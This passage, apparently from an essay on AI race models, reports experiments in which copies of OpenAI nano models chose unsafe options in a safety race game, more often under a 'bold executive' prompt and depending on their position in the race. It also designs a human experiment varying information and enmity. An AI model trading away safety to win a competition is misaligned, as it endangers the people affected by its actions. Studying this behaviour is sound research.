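Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five copies of the same OpenAI model. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. Neither result isolates the effect of competition, because the payoffs changed with the number of players. If everyone is safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a pair and a third of a unit in a group of three, but loses 0.2 units in a group of five.

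In these races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the prompt described a bold executive, it was unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from unsafe players moving into the lead, which also complicates the human data. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano.

### Testing enmity and information directly

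Neither study varied enmity. The loser always kept its income from the rounds and never received a share of the prize. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments, cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which people in other contests often took more risks when the winner got a larger share of the reward.

The studies didn't vary information either, since every player could see the full history of the race. Players also started from the same position and could pull ahead only through their own choices, so a lead in these races is not the same as higher capability in the 2013 model. The human players competed for a prize worth only £2.

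A direct test could use the 2013 game almost unchanged, with pairs of players and a random draw to decide whether the winner's AI causes a disaster. After a safe win, the winner could receive £10 and the loser £10 × (1 − e), while both would receive nothing after a disaster. Paying the loser of a safe race £7.50, £5 or nothing would set e at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

The experimenters could vary information by showing players both capabilities, only their own, or neither until they had chosen. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the 2013 formulas predict a disaster risk of 0% with no information, 56% with private information and 42% with public information. Players would earn an average of about £7.50, £3.30 and £4.40 in those three cases, using the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Raising µ to 4 should make private information safer than public.

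The 42% figure is based on the assumption that players with public information settle on the safest possible equilibrium, and the experiment could show whether people do. Experimenters could read the risk directly from the winner's chosen safety level, without having to count disasters.

Players should face a new rival in every race, so that they have time to learn the game but can't reward or punish the same rival over several races, which might hide the effect of information. A separate experiment could come closer to testing Fudenberg and Koh's results on transparency by keeping the same pairs for many rounds, making the setback hit both players, and delaying the news of each other's moves. Randomly giving one player a head start would also show whether being behind causes unsafe choices.

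The design could also cover an e above 1. Suppose each player starts with £10, a safe win adds £5, a rival's safe win takes away the £10, and a disaster leaves both players with their £10. Then e is 3, which is high enough for public information to be the safest condition if µ is 1.

People may care about their partner's earnings, which complicates the experiment. If a player values each pound the other receives at 20p, a payment scheme meant to produce an e of 0.5 produces 0.36, and the predicted risk with public information falls from 42% to 32%. If the player instead dislikes the other's gains by the same amount, e is 0.67. Experimenters could measure these preferences beforehand by asking people to divide money with a stranger, much as Fernández Domingos and Han used gambles to measure attitudes to risk.
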